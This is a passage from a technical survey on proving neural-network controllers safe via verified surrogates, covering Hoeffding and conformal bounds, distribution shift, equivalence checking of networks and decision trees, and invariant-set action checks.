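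Staying close to a reference also helps only if the reference keeps far enough from danger. The paper shows two simulated descents in which the lander stays inside the calculated bounds, but one of them ends in a failed landing.

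## Statistical bounds on the difference

For some networks, typically those that steer from camera images, nobody can compute the largest deviation from the surrogate. Even a small grey image of 64 × 64 pixels gives the network 4,096 inputs, and no simple formula describes which images the camera will produce in a given state. A bound on the network's output over all conceivable images would be too large to be useful, because most of those images are noise that no camera would record.

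An engineer can still run both controllers and measure how much they differ. Hoeffding's inequality and conformal prediction turn these measurements into bounds that hold with a stated probability. To use Hoeffding's inequality, the engineer chooses a tolerated difference and estimates the share of runs that stay within it. Conformal prediction starts from a chosen share, say 95%, and the engineer looks for a difference that this share of runs stays within.

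### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose that each test run either passes or fails, and that the starts are independent draws from one distribution. The true share of passes is the probability that a new run passes. After p runs, Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely the observed share is to be far from the true one:

P(|observed share − true share| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2pε²).

With 1,000 runs and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.3%. If 97% of the runs pass, we can therefore be 98.7% confident that the controller's true pass rate is at least 92%. The 98.7% describes the reliability of the test, meaning that if many people repeated it, at most 1.3% of them would get a pass rate that is off by 5 percentage points or more.

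Usually the engineer chooses the error probability δ first and solves for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2p)).

### A reactor controller with 34,980 test runs

In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) applied this inequality to a neural network that copies a model predictive controller (MPC). The network sets the coolant flow, between 0 and 2, in a simulated chemical reactor whose state variables are temperature and concentration. They designed the MPC to stay safe and stable if each action is off by at most 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the range. An older design method based on Lipschitz constants would have tolerated an error of at most 10^−41, which no trained network could achieve.

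The network was trained on 1.6 million of the MPC's decisions and then tested in 34,980 simulated runs with random starts. A run passed if the network's action stayed within 0.0051 of the MPC's at every step until the state reached a small set around the target, where a simple controller with its own guarantee takes over. The network was in control during these runs, so the test covered the states that its actions lead to.

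In all, 99.87% of the runs passed. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, and the calculation is:

- ln(2/0.01) = ln(200) ≈ 5.298
- 5.298 / (2 × 34,980) ≈ 0.0000757
- ε = √0.0000757 ≈ 0.0087
- 0.9987 − 0.0087 = 0.9900

With 99% confidence, the network is safe and stable from at least 99% of random starting states. The procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC.

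The result only just reaches 99%. About 45 runs failed, and the test would not have passed with 46 failures. The margin is this narrow because the procedure adds runs until the test passes. Stopping at the first pass normally weakens the stated confidence, but Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative here that stopping early has little effect. An exact binomial calculation with 45 failures bounds the true failure rate at about 0.18%, also with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it does not take into account that failures are rare. Even if every run had passed, it would have required about 26,500 runs to support the 99% claim, while the exact calculation requires 459.

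The comparison with the MPC is not strictly necessary for this claim. In every run that passed, the simulation had already shown that the network stayed safe. Counting safe runs would have given at least as high a percentage, without solving the MPC's optimisation problem at each step, which took 0.71 seconds on average.

The comparison is more useful if the MPC reserves part of its margin for model errors. Nubert, Köhler and colleagues did this for a robot arm in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2020). They measured how much the arm's movements differed from the model's predictions, subtracted an allowance for this from the margin, and left the rest for copying errors. Their network has about 5 million parameters and takes 11 inputs, eight for the arm's state and three for the target position.

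Only about 90% of the sampled points met the criterion, which is too few for a guarantee about whole runs. If the failures were independent, a run of 20 points would pass only 12% of the time. Nubert and colleagues acknowledge this and report no failures in their experiments with the network, although it sometimes exceeded the limits on the arm's acceleration. Even a higher pass rate in simulation would not guarantee the same rate on the real arm, which visits slightly different states where the copying error could be larger.

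### Conformal prediction with 60 runs

Conformal prediction needs a score for each run. For example, the network and the surrogate can each control a copy of the machine, starting from the same state, and the score can be the largest distance between the two copies' states at any step. Suppose we have scores from 60 runs with random starts and want an upper bound on a new run's score that holds with a probability of at least 95%.

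If the new start comes from the same distribution as the other 60, the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 61 places when all the scores are sorted. The chance that it is among the lowest 58 is 58/61, or 95.1%. In that case it is no larger than the bound, which is the 58th smallest of the original 60 scores.

With k runs and an error probability α, the bound is the score with rank (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 60 runs and α = 0.05, this is 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, which rounds up to 58. With fewer than 19 runs, the rank for 95% would exceed the number of scores, so there would be no finite bound. The method requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

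The 95% is an average over all possible sets of 60 runs. The bound from a particular set covers less than 95% of new runs in about 42% of cases, and less than 90% in about 5%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of new runs can use the largest of the 60 scores instead. This agrees with the earlier 3/n rule, since 3/60 is 5%.

The surrogate also has to be final before the 60 runs begin. If someone retrains it until the bound looks good, the last bound may be good partly by luck.

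### Verifying a camera-based controller through small networks

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, combined conformal prediction with a verified surrogate. Their original networks receive a 64 × 64 image and a velocity, and have 10 or 12 convolutional layers. The surrogates are networks with two layers of 20 units that receive the exact state instead of an image. The method assumes that the state fully determines the image, and that engineers can record both together in a test facility. It has five steps:

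1. Run the original network from random starts and train a surrogate on its actions. The training also keeps the surrogate's output from changing too steeply, which makes verification easier.
2. Compute the surrogate's reachable sets with an ordinary verification tool.
3. Run both controllers from 60 random starts and compute a conformal bound on their difference.
4. Enlarge the reachable sets by this bound and check whether the final set lies inside the goal.
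5. If the check fails although simulations succeed, retrain the surrogate or divide the starts into smaller regions with separate surrogates and bounds.

Step 3 can use either the trajectory difference or the action difference. The trajectory difference is the largest distance between the two runs, and step 4 adds it to the edges of each reachable set. The action difference is the largest gap between the two controllers' actions, and step 4 adds it to the surrogate's output at every time step, as in the transfer theorem.

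They tested three simulated tasks. The pendulum's angle had to be between 0 and 0.35 radians after 30 steps, the mountain car had to be at the top after 60, and the cart and pole had to be within limits on position and angle after 20. They checked only the final step. To measure success, they divided the starting states into small cells and simulated 10 runs of the original network from each. They counted a cell as truly safe if all 10 runs ended in the goal. The table shows what percentage of the truly safe cells each version verified.

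| Task | No surrogate | Trajectory difference, one surrogate | Trajectory difference, several | Action difference, one surrogate | Action difference, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6 | 46.6 | 79.4 | 6.0 | 40.5 |
| Mountain car | 46.9 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 10.5 | 26.6 |
| Cart and pole | 67.0 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 72.4 |

The version without a surrogate applies conformal prediction directly to the original network's runs. With several surrogates and the trajectory difference, the method verified more cells on every task from the same number of runs. This is probably because the outcome of a run varies a lot across a region of starting states, while the difference between two similar controllers varies much less. The reachability computation accounts exactly for the variation in outcomes, so the 60 runs only have to cover the variation in the difference.

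Using several surrogates helped most on the pendulum, where four of them raised the verified share from 46.6% to 79.4%. Each surrogate had to imitate the network from only a quarter of the starting states, so the differences between surrogate and network were smaller. On the mountain car, ten surrogates barely changed the verified share for the trajectory version but more than doubled it for the action version.

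When Geng and colleagues added noise to the state before generating each image, the method verified fewer cells. At the higher of two noise levels, the trajectory version with several surrogates verified 52.7% of the safe pendulum cells and 41.9% of the safe mountain car cells.

### Why the action difference verifies less

Geng and colleagues attribute the low shares for a single surrogate to its loose bound on the actions, which makes the reachable sets too large. A bound on the action difference also allows for the worst possible error at every step, while the trajectory difference measures the combined effect of the errors that actually occurred.

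In the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with initial states within 0.5 of zero, the surrogate u = −0.7x and the network u = −0.6x give actions that differ by at most 0.05 in the same state. A constant error of 0.05 in one direction would eventually shift the state by 0.1. In the actual runs, the gap between the two states peaks at 0.055 after two steps and then shrinks, because the action difference shrinks along with the state. Enlarging the sets by the trajectory difference therefore adds about half as much as enlarging them by the constant-error bound.

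Geng and colleagues define the action difference in two ways. In the main text, they compare the network's action in its own run with the surrogate's action in the surrogate's run, where the states may already differ. The algorithm in their appendix compares both actions in the state that the network has reached. The transfer theorem requires the appendix definition.

### What the 95% covers

In their first two theorems, Geng and colleagues claim that the enlarged sets contain the network's entire reachable set with a probability of at least 1 − α, which is 95% in the experiments. This would cover every start in the region. The proofs in the appendix support only a weaker statement:

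The network's run from a new start, drawn at random from the distribution used for the 60 runs, has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the enlarged sets.

The proof for the trajectory version starts from the conformal result, which covers one random start. The next step is that if the run from any start satisfies the bound with 95% probability, then all runs together satisfy it with 95% probability. This step is wrong, because each run can be very likely to satisfy the bound while it is very unlikely that all of them do. The proof for the action version contains the same error.

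Suppose the network fails badly from 1% of the starts and closely matches the surrogate from the rest. The 58th smallest of 60 scores reflects these failures only if at least three of the 60 runs began from that 1%, which happens about 2% of the time. Otherwise, the enlarged sets do not contain the failing runs. The weaker statement is still true, since a random start has a 99% chance of falling outside that 1%.

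Theorem 3 makes the even stronger claim that, with 95% probability, every start the method marks as safe is safe. The experiments contradict it. With several surrogates and the trajectory difference, 0.15% of the pendulum cells marked as safe and 2.1% of the mountain car cells contained a start from which a simulated run missed the goal. The guarantee therefore failed in two of the three tasks. If the theorem held, two or more failures in three independent tasks would happen less than 1% of the time.

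The 95% guarantee implies that at most 5% of all starts are marked as safe and still fail. It does not apply separately to the starts marked as safe. On the pendulum, the method marked about 29% of starts as safe, so the guarantee would allow roughly one in six of those to fail. The failure rate measured in tests was far lower, but the guarantee does not imply that lower rate.

### Dividing the error probability among regions

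Geng and colleagues divided the pendulum's starts into 64 regions and computed a 95% bound for each. These bounds are sufficient for a claim about one random start, which lies in only one region, but the error probabilities add up when a claim covers all 64 regions at once. Keeping the total at 5% would allow each region an error probability of only 0.078%, and a finite bound at that level requires at least 1,279 runs per region instead of 60. The appendix proof for several surrogates does not include this adjustment, although its theorem covers all the regions together.

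*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, divides the error probability correctly and states the guarantee for a random run. It covers machines in which a network estimates part of the state from an image and a known controller acts on the estimate. The only unknown is the estimation error, which can be much larger in some states than in others, so Geng, Waite and colleagues compute a separate bound for each region of states. Because a run can pass through several regions, the error probabilities for all regions must add up to at most 5%. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), a shorter study from earlier that year, had already stated the guarantee in terms of random starts and noise.

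For a mountain car with blurred images, the 2025 follow-up used 500 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 others to compute the bounds, and 2,000 more as a test. Keeping these runs separate avoids choosing a design that looks good by luck. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable sets over 90 steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result from a method whose bounds depend on the time step. The errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of the test runs. The smaller reachable sets took longer to verify, at 256 hours instead of 48.

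### Covering every start takes far more runs

More runs can shrink the bad region that a test might miss, but ruling it out requires further assumptions. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) studied how many runs it takes for every reachable state to be within a distance r of the estimated reachable set. They assume that the closed loop can pull nearby states apart only at a limited rate, that the set of initial states has no thin spikes, and that the sampling does not neglect any part of that set.

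Under these assumptions, the required number of runs grows roughly like (gR/r)^n. Here n is the number of state variables, R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starts, and g is the most by which the distance between two states can grow during a run. Suppose distances can at most double and r is a tenth of R. By their lower bound, any estimate from independent random runs has a more than 5% chance of missing this accuracy on some system if it uses fewer than about:

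- 115 runs with two state variables;
- 11,500 runs with four;
- 115 million runs with eight.

The lower bound does not apply if the engineer uses earlier results to choose each start. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a method that searches for informative starts needed fewer runs, but the number of runs still grew quickly with the number of state variables.

The assumption about nearby states is also a problem for camera-based networks. If a small change in the image can make the action jump, two neighbouring starts can lead to very different runs, and g has no useful limit. Justifying the assumption would require bounding how steeply the network's action can change with the state, which is about as hard as bounding its deviation.

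### Comparing success rates

Another approach compares how often the two controllers succeed, without matching individual runs. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) defines two systems as conformant if their probabilities of meeting a requirement differ by less than a number c. The method can check a family of requirements at once, such as "the car is back near the centre of its lane within τ seconds" for every τ. The test runs both systems from random starts, plots each system's share of successes against τ, and measures the largest gap between the two curves. It keeps adding runs until it can decide with the desired confidence whether the true gap is below c.

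Wang and colleagues compared an MPC that keeps a simulated car in its lane with neural networks that copy it. For a network with 30 units per layer, the gap was close to 1, so at some point nearly all runs with one controller had succeeded and almost none with the other. With 45 units per layer, the gap was about 0.36. The larger network passed the test for c = 0.40 but failed it for 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. They conclude that a sufficiently large network can replace the MPC, but a gap of about 36 percentage points is weak support for that.

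If the surrogate is proved safe, a small gap in failure probability also limits the network's failure rate. But as with fidelity scores, the runs needed to show that the gap is small would bound the network's failure rate without the surrogate. A small gap also does not show that the controllers behave alike from the same starting state, since each could fail in 1% of runs but from completely different starting states.

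### When conditions change

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the test runs. In the example with a bad region of 1%, if the machine moves to a site where every run starts in that region, the network fails every time, although the original 95% statement was correct. For a camera-based network, new lighting or a dirty lens can have the same effect. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among the conditions that can change for a self-driving car.

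If the change is limited, a larger bound can compensate for it. Suppose no event's probability changes by more than 3 percentage points. A bound that covered 95% of runs before the change then covers at least 92% afterwards, so the engineer can aim for 98% to ensure at least 95%. With 60 runs, this means using the largest score instead of the 58th smallest, since 61 × 0.98 rounds up to 60. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes this kind of correction for a broader class of measures of change. The original runs contain no information about the size of the change, so the engineer has to justify the 3-point limit in some other way.

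If the change is known in detail, the engineer can instead give more weight to test runs that resemble the new conditions. The weights depend on the ratio of each situation's new probability to its old one, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to determine in high-dimensional spaces, which would include images. Its method sets an upper limit on the ratio rather than estimating it. If no situation becomes more than twice as likely, an error probability of 5% rises to at most 10%. The engineer can enforce such a limit on changes caused by a new version of the controller, but not on changes in the weather.

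The most direct remedy is to collect new runs under the conditions of use. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a controller that includes a safety filter, using random starts from the distribution expected in deployment. It models the probability of a safe run, after N runs with k failures, as a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With no failures, this agrees closely with the 3/n rule. But collecting these runs on a real machine means letting a network without a safety proof control it, so engineers need a realistic simulator or a backup controller.

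## Checking whether both controllers choose the same action

When the controllers choose among a few fixed actions, a deviation bound is of little use. An engineer can instead check whether both take the same action. Where they do, the surrogate's proof needs no margin for deviation.

### Three notions of equivalence

Most work on this question compares two neural networks. For discrete actions, such a network computes a score for each action, and the machine takes the action with the highest score. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, define several ways in which two networks can be equivalent on a region. Three of them matter for controllers:

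| Notion | What must hold in every state of the region | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equivalence | Both controllers output exactly the same numbers | Exact conversions |
| Equivalence within a tolerance ε | The outputs differ by less than ε | Continuous actions |
| Same-top-choice equivalence | Both controllers give the highest score to the same action | Discrete actions |

For discrete actions, strict equivalence is more than a safety argument needs. If one network gives three actions the scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, both take the second action even though their scores differ. For continuous actions, strict equivalence is practically unattainable, so the check uses a tolerance instead, which is a limit, fixed in advance, on how far the two controllers' actions may differ.

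Similar scores do not guarantee that both controllers choose the same action. They can also agree when their scores are very different. For example, if one controller scores two actions 1 and 0 and the other scores them 100 and 0, both choose the first. A tree with a fixed action in each leaf has no scores, so an engineer can only compare its action with the network's top choice. Both controllers also need the same rule for breaking ties.

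If a program matches a surrogate and the surrogate matches the network, then the program matches the network. This holds for both strict and same-top-choice equivalence. When the matches are approximate, the tolerances add up, so two comparisons with a tolerance of 0.05 each guarantee agreement only to within 0.1. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses this approach for parts of language models, checking a short program against a surrogate and the surrogate against the network's outputs. The conclusion holds only if both checks cover every input in the same finite set.

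### Identical actions give identical trajectories

The check only has to cover R, the set of states that the closed loop can reach with the surrogate in control, from any allowed start and under any permitted disturbance.

If N(x) = s(x) for every x in R, the network and the surrogate produce identical trajectories from every allowed starting state under the same disturbances.

We prove this by induction. Suppose both closed loops start in the same state and receive the same disturbances. If both are in state x at step t, then x is in R because the surrogate's run has reached it, so both controllers take the same action there. Since the disturbance is also the same, both loops move to the same next state. The two runs are therefore in the same state at every step.

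The whole proof therefore also applies to the network. If the surrogate avoids the unsafe states, reaches its goal within 30 steps, or fails with a probability of at most 0.1%, the network does too.

If both controllers choose the same action at every state in R, the surrogate's reachable set, the network can't leave R, because it would first have to take a different action somewhere in R. Checking any looser deviation bound only on R would be circular, because the network might leave R. The engineer doesn't need to know R exactly and can check any set that contains it, such as an invariant set or the boxes from a reachability tool.

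A proof for a fixed number of steps requires even less. Suppose the system is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and the three-leaf tree pushes by 0.3 toward zero when |x| is above 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. The network follows the same rule with a threshold of 0.15, and all runs start between 0.4 and 0.5 without disturbances. With the tree in control, the state is between 0.18 and 0.30 after one step and between −0.084 and 0.06 after two. None of these states has |x| between 0.1 and 0.15, where the controllers disagree, so their first three actions are identical. After the third action, some runs are at about −0.101, where the tree pushes and the network does nothing, so a proof for three steps transfers but a longer one does not.

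Both controllers must choose their actions from the current state x alone. If a controller also uses stored information, such as its previous instruction, x has to include it. If the network chooses actions at random with learned probabilities, the result applies only to a version that always takes the most probable action, and only if that version is the one that runs.

Identical trajectories also mean that the network performs no better than the surrogate while the proof's assumptions hold. The result is most useful if the network is already in service, runs faster on the available hardware, or performs better in conditions the proof doesn't cover, such as stronger gusts.

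### Why a small tree rarely matches a network

Suppose the state consists of two numbers p and q between −1 and 1, and the network pushes right if p + q is above 0 and left otherwise. A decision tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase.

The best staircase with k columns of equal width crosses the diagonal in the middle of each column. This leaves two triangles of disagreement per column, and the triangles in all the columns add up to 1/(4k) of the square. A tree with 25 columns has 50 leaves and disagrees with the network on 1% of the square. Reducing the disagreement to 0.01% takes 5,000 leaves, and no finite number of leaves reduces it to zero.

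Farooq and Iqbal's decision trees for drones never matched their networks completely. Each tree had about 1,800 leaves at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Trees with slanted tests can match a network exactly, and Chang and colleagues convert a network into a tree of this kind that is equivalent to it by construction.

Restricting the check to R helps only if the surrogate stays away from the strips along the boundary where the two controllers disagree. A controller that balances a pole by alternating between left and right keeps crossing that boundary, so R will usually contain some of these strips. R is more likely to avoid them in a task with few switches between actions.

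Exact equality is much easier to achieve when the states form a finite grid. Boniol and colleagues note that, for a fixed order of the tested bits, every function on such a grid has exactly one binary decision diagram. Two controllers in this form are therefore equivalent exactly when their diagrams are identical, so no search is needed. The order of the bits greatly affects a diagram's size. Reordering them shrank one of the ACAS Xu diagrams from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

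### What a failed check still provides

When a solver refutes equivalence, it returns a concrete state in which the controllers disagree. The engineer can check whether the surrogate reaches that state, since the region may be larger than R. If it does, the engineer can simulate the network from there. Disagreement does not imply the network is unsafe, because both actions may be safe.

The engineer can divide the region into boxes, check each one, and cut the boxes that fail into smaller ones. This produces a set of boxes where the controllers provably choose the same action, and a remainder where the solver found a disagreement or ran out of time. If the system never enters the remainder under the distilled controller, it follows the same trajectories under the neural policy, so the safety proof applies to both.

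The hybrid design for ACAS Xu uses such a map at run time, consulting the original table in every box that has no proof. Christensen and colleagues report that the two best networks in that design agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. The stored table entries took up 162 kB and 39 kB, a tiny fraction of the networks' size.

The same design makes little sense with a tree as the fallback. If the controller uses the network's action when it matches the tree's, and the tree's action otherwise, it always takes the tree's action, so the engineer could run the tree alone.

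### Putting both networks into one solver query

Eleftheriadis and colleagues describe both networks to the solver Z3 as constraints on the same input x, with each unit either on or off as in the mixed-integer formulation. They then add the opposite of what they want to prove. With two actions, the scores y₁ and y₂ from one network and y₁′ and y₂′ from the other, this is

(y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₂′ > y₁′) or (y₂ > y₁ and y₁′ ≥ y₂′).

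If the constraints have no solution, the networks always make the same choice. Any solution is a state of disagreement.

In one test, Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared three versions of a neural network that steers a car in its lane, trained for 30, 35 and 40 passes through the data. The network copies a model predictive controller and computes a steering angle between −1.04 and 1.04 radians from six inputs. On a laptop, the solver Z3 took about two seconds per pair to show that no two versions were strictly equivalent, meaning that their outputs were not always identical. It could not determine within ten minutes whether the steering angles always stay within 0.5 radians of each other. That tolerance, nearly 29 degrees, is already too loose for most safety proofs.

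They also compared eight pairs of networks that detect three consecutive ones in a string of ten bits. They used Z3 to check whether the two networks in each pair always have the same top choice. Z3 found a disagreement in five pairs, ran out of time on the two largest, and proved one pair equivalent in 182 seconds. The equivalent pair was a network with one layer of 35 units and one with two layers of 15. Ten bits allow only 1,024 strings, so running both networks on all of them would have been far faster.

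Proving equivalence took much longer than refuting it, because a refutation needs only one state where the controllers differ, while a proof has to cover every state. In another test, Eleftheriadis and colleagues changed a single weight in a digit-recognition network with 7,960 parameters. Z3 proved in 30 seconds that the outputs of the original and changed networks stay within a generous tolerance of each other, but it timed out when checking whether their top choices always match. With two weights changed, it timed out on every check.

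### Enumerating the pieces on which both networks are linear

A ReLU network is linear wherever no unit switches on or off. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, use this to compare two networks piece by piece:

1. Feed the whole region into one network as a set. Whenever a unit is on for some states in the set and off for others, cut the set in two.
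2. Feed each finished piece through the other network, and cut it further in the same way.
3. Both networks are now linear on every piece. A linear program finds the largest difference between their outputs, or a state where their top choices differ.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially. The improved method avoids many of the cuts by enclosing a unit's output in a slightly larger shape and cutting only if the result is too loose. This reduced the total time on nine test problems from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. A simulated version that was given the correct stopping points in advance took 635 seconds, so better rules for choosing the cuts could still reduce the time by more than half.

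Four of the problems compared ACAS Xu networks with retrained or smaller copies, using a tolerance of 0.05 and only part of the input space. Path enumeration proved equivalence in 85 to 327 seconds. A mixed-integer program took 320 seconds on one of the four and failed to finish the others within three hours. The mixed-integer program was faster on four of the five digit-recognition problems, which have 64 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

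The method is also good at finding disagreements. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues built 900 regions around known disagreements and allowed two minutes for each region. Path enumeration found disagreements in 890 regions, while the better of two mixed-integer versions found them in 315. This comparison measures how well each method searches a region, but random sampling had produced the disagreements, so they were already easy to find.

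The paper also proves that checking whether two ReLU networks are equivalent within a tolerance is coNP-complete. A disagreement is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can rule out all disagreements in reasonable time for every pair of networks. Proving a single-step property of one network is equally hard in this sense.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Suppose two networks have similar weights, so that a unit in one computes max(0, x) and the matching unit in the other computes max(0, 0.98x), with x between −1 and 1. Comparing the two output ranges again gives a loose bound. It allows a difference of up to 1, although the outputs never differ by more than 0.02 for the same x.

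Differential verification carries a bound on the difference from layer to layer. Before the units apply max, their inputs differ by 0.02x, which is at most 0.02. Afterwards the difference is still at most 0.02, because max(0, ·) never increases the distance between two numbers. Now let the next layer multiply the outputs a and b by 2 and 2.01. The new difference is

2a − 2.01b = 2(a − b) − 0.01b.

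The first term is at most 0.04 in size and the second at most 0.0098, which gives a bound of about 0.05. The true maximum is 0.03, while the separate ranges would give a bound of 2. An example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows that the tracked difference remains exactly zero for two identical copies of a network.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, implemented this idea in a tool called VeryDiff. They tested it on networks and pruned copies, which have some weights or units removed. The table shows how many queries each tool resolved when checking equivalence within a tolerance.

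| Tool | ACAS Xu, proved | ACAS Xu, refuted | Digits, proved | Digits, refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| Path enumeration | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| Mixed-integer program | 16 | 3 | not tested | not tested |

VeryDiff proved the most queries in both groups. It was typically about 15 times faster than alpha-beta-CROWN on the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved. On the digit networks, it refuted fewer queries than alpha-beta-CROWN or path enumeration, so an engineer who suspects a disagreement should also try another tool.

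The advantage depends on how similar the two networks' weights are. The 2021 path-enumeration study tested ReluDiff, an earlier differential tool, and it was fast when the copy differed only by rounding. On retrained networks, whose weights differed by 0.48 on average, ReluDiff was slower than path enumeration and ran out of time for small tolerances. Differential tools probably help little when a small network is distilled from a large one, because the units of the two networks have no natural pairing.

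### Equivalence only where the network is confident

Tracking the difference between the two networks slowed VeryDiff down when it checked same-top-choice equivalence, because one network may score left above right by an arbitrarily small margin. If the tracked difference allows that margin to shrink by even 0.01, VeryDiff cannot rule out that the other network scores right higher. Teuber, Kern and colleagues argue that this is a limit of the approach, not of their tool. They also proved that checking same-top-choice equivalence is coNP-complete, so in theory it is as hard as checking whether the outputs agree within a tolerance.

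They address this by requiring the two networks to choose the same action only where the original is confident. Many networks convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and the highest probability serves as the confidence. If the confidence is at least c, where c is 0.5 or more, the highest score leads every other by at least ln(c/(1 − c)). For c = 0.9, this lead is ln 9, or about 2.2. If each score differs by at most 1.09 between the two networks, the lead shrinks by at most 2.18, so both networks choose the same action wherever the original is at least 90% confident.

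VeryDiff proved 77 such queries on networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 18. Some of the guarantees were very weak. For three networks, both tools succeeded only at a confidence of 1 − 10^−7, which may exclude almost all inputs.

Excluding low-confidence states leaves a serious gap for a controller. Confidence is lowest near the boundary between two actions, where a tree or a smaller network is most likely to choose a different action from the neural policy. The identical-trajectories result still applies if the surrogate's closed loop never enters a low-confidence state, but that condition needs a separate proof.

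*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the tracking itself with a tool called SABRE, which splits a problem according to which of two paired units has the larger input. Once that is known, the difference between the units' outputs must lie between zero and the difference between their inputs, which removes much of the slack. On 817 problems, this method solved more cases in less time than splitting on whether individual units are on or off. However, the problems compare one network's outputs for two nearby inputs, so the results do not show how well the method would compare two different networks.

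### When the surrogate is a tree

Most equivalence tools take two networks as input. Differential verification does not apply here because a tree has no layers to pair with the network's. But the check becomes simpler, because the tree's action is fixed within each leaf. The engineer only has to show that the network scores this action highest everywhere in the leaf's box, which is an ordinary single-step property of one network. A tree with 16 leaves and three actions requires at most 32 comparisons of two scores, which can all run in parallel.

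Suppose the network pushes right when p + 0.5q is positive, where p is a pole's angle and q is how fast the angle changes. One leaf pushes right for p from 0.2 to 1 and q from −0.2 to 1. The expression is at least 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 there, so the controllers agree throughout the leaf. A neighbouring leaf also pushes right, for p from 0.05 to 0.2 and the same range of q. At p = 0.05 and q = −0.2, the expression falls to −0.05, so the network pushes left. Splitting this leaf at q = 0 proves that the controllers agree in the upper part, while the disagreement remains in the lower part.

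Verifying the tree may already have produced the boxes for this check. The tree verifiers described earlier cut each reachable set along the tree's splits, so every piece has a single action. The engineer then runs the network verifier once on each piece to establish the identical-trajectories result. Requiring the tree's action to lead by a small margin, say 0.001, also protects the result from rounding errors smaller than that margin.

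### Could the solver verify the network directly?

For a property of a single decision, checking equivalence is about as hard as verifying the network directly, so a solver that can settle equivalence could usually verify the network without a surrogate. A surrogate is more useful for closed-loop safety, which usually concerns many decisions, because the equivalence check still concerns only one.

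A direct query about T steps contains T copies of the network and the physics between them. Chang and colleagues tried such queries for networks and for their equivalent trees. On the cart and pole, no query about more than 10 steps finished within 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours). On the mountain car, queries about a network with one hidden unit exceeded this limit beyond 38 steps, and queries about its three-leaf tree exceeded it beyond 64. An equivalence query contains one copy of the network and no physics, however long the run is.

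Computing reachable sets one step at a time avoids the need for a copy of the network at each step, but the enclosures of the network's output get looser over successive steps. An equivalence check avoids this problem because it compares the two controllers at each state separately. The many-step computation then involves only the surrogate.

Direct verification has no general solution for runs of unlimited length. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can decide for every network controller whether the closed loop ever reaches a given set of states. This holds even when the network's output simply becomes the next state. Their networks have three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and each pass simulates one step of a simple computer, so deciding reachability would mean deciding whether an arbitrary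 program ever stops. The same limit applies to trees, so it does not by itself favour the surrogate. The surrogate's practical advantage is that engineers have found proofs covering runs of unlimited length for some small trees, and an equivalence check can extend such a proof to a network without repeating the search.

The objection is stronger when the surrogate's proof supplies an invariant set. The engineer can then check directly whether the network's action takes the system from every state in the set to a state in the set. This check also covers only one step, although it has to include the physics, and a network can pass it even where it disagrees with the surrogate.

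## Checking only that the network's action is one the proof allows

If a safety proof rests on an invariant set, each action only has to keep the system in that set. The surrogate's action does this, but usually many others do too, so a network can be safe even if its actions aren't close to the surrogate's.

In the running example, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), take all safe states, |x| ≤ 1, as the invariant set. The next state stays in the set if 1.2x + u lies between −1 and 1, so the allowed actions in state x are

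−1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2x.

The table compares this range with the surrogate −0.7x and with the earlier network, which copies the surrogate up to |x| = 0.5 and outputs 0 beyond that.

| State x | Allowed actions | Surrogate | Network | Does the network pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6 to 0.4 | −0.35 | −0.35 | Yes |
| 0.8 | −1.96 to 0.04 | −0.56 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | −2.08 to −0.08 | −0.63 | 0 | No |
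| 1 | −2.2 to −0.2 | −0.70 | 0 | No |

The network passes the check up to |x| = 0.83 and fails for larger |x|, so an engineer can retrain it on exactly the states where it fails. The check also accepts the network −1.5x, which the transfer theorem could not prove safe because it deviates too much from the surrogate. The check rejects the unsafe network −0.1x, whose action at x = 1 is −0.1.

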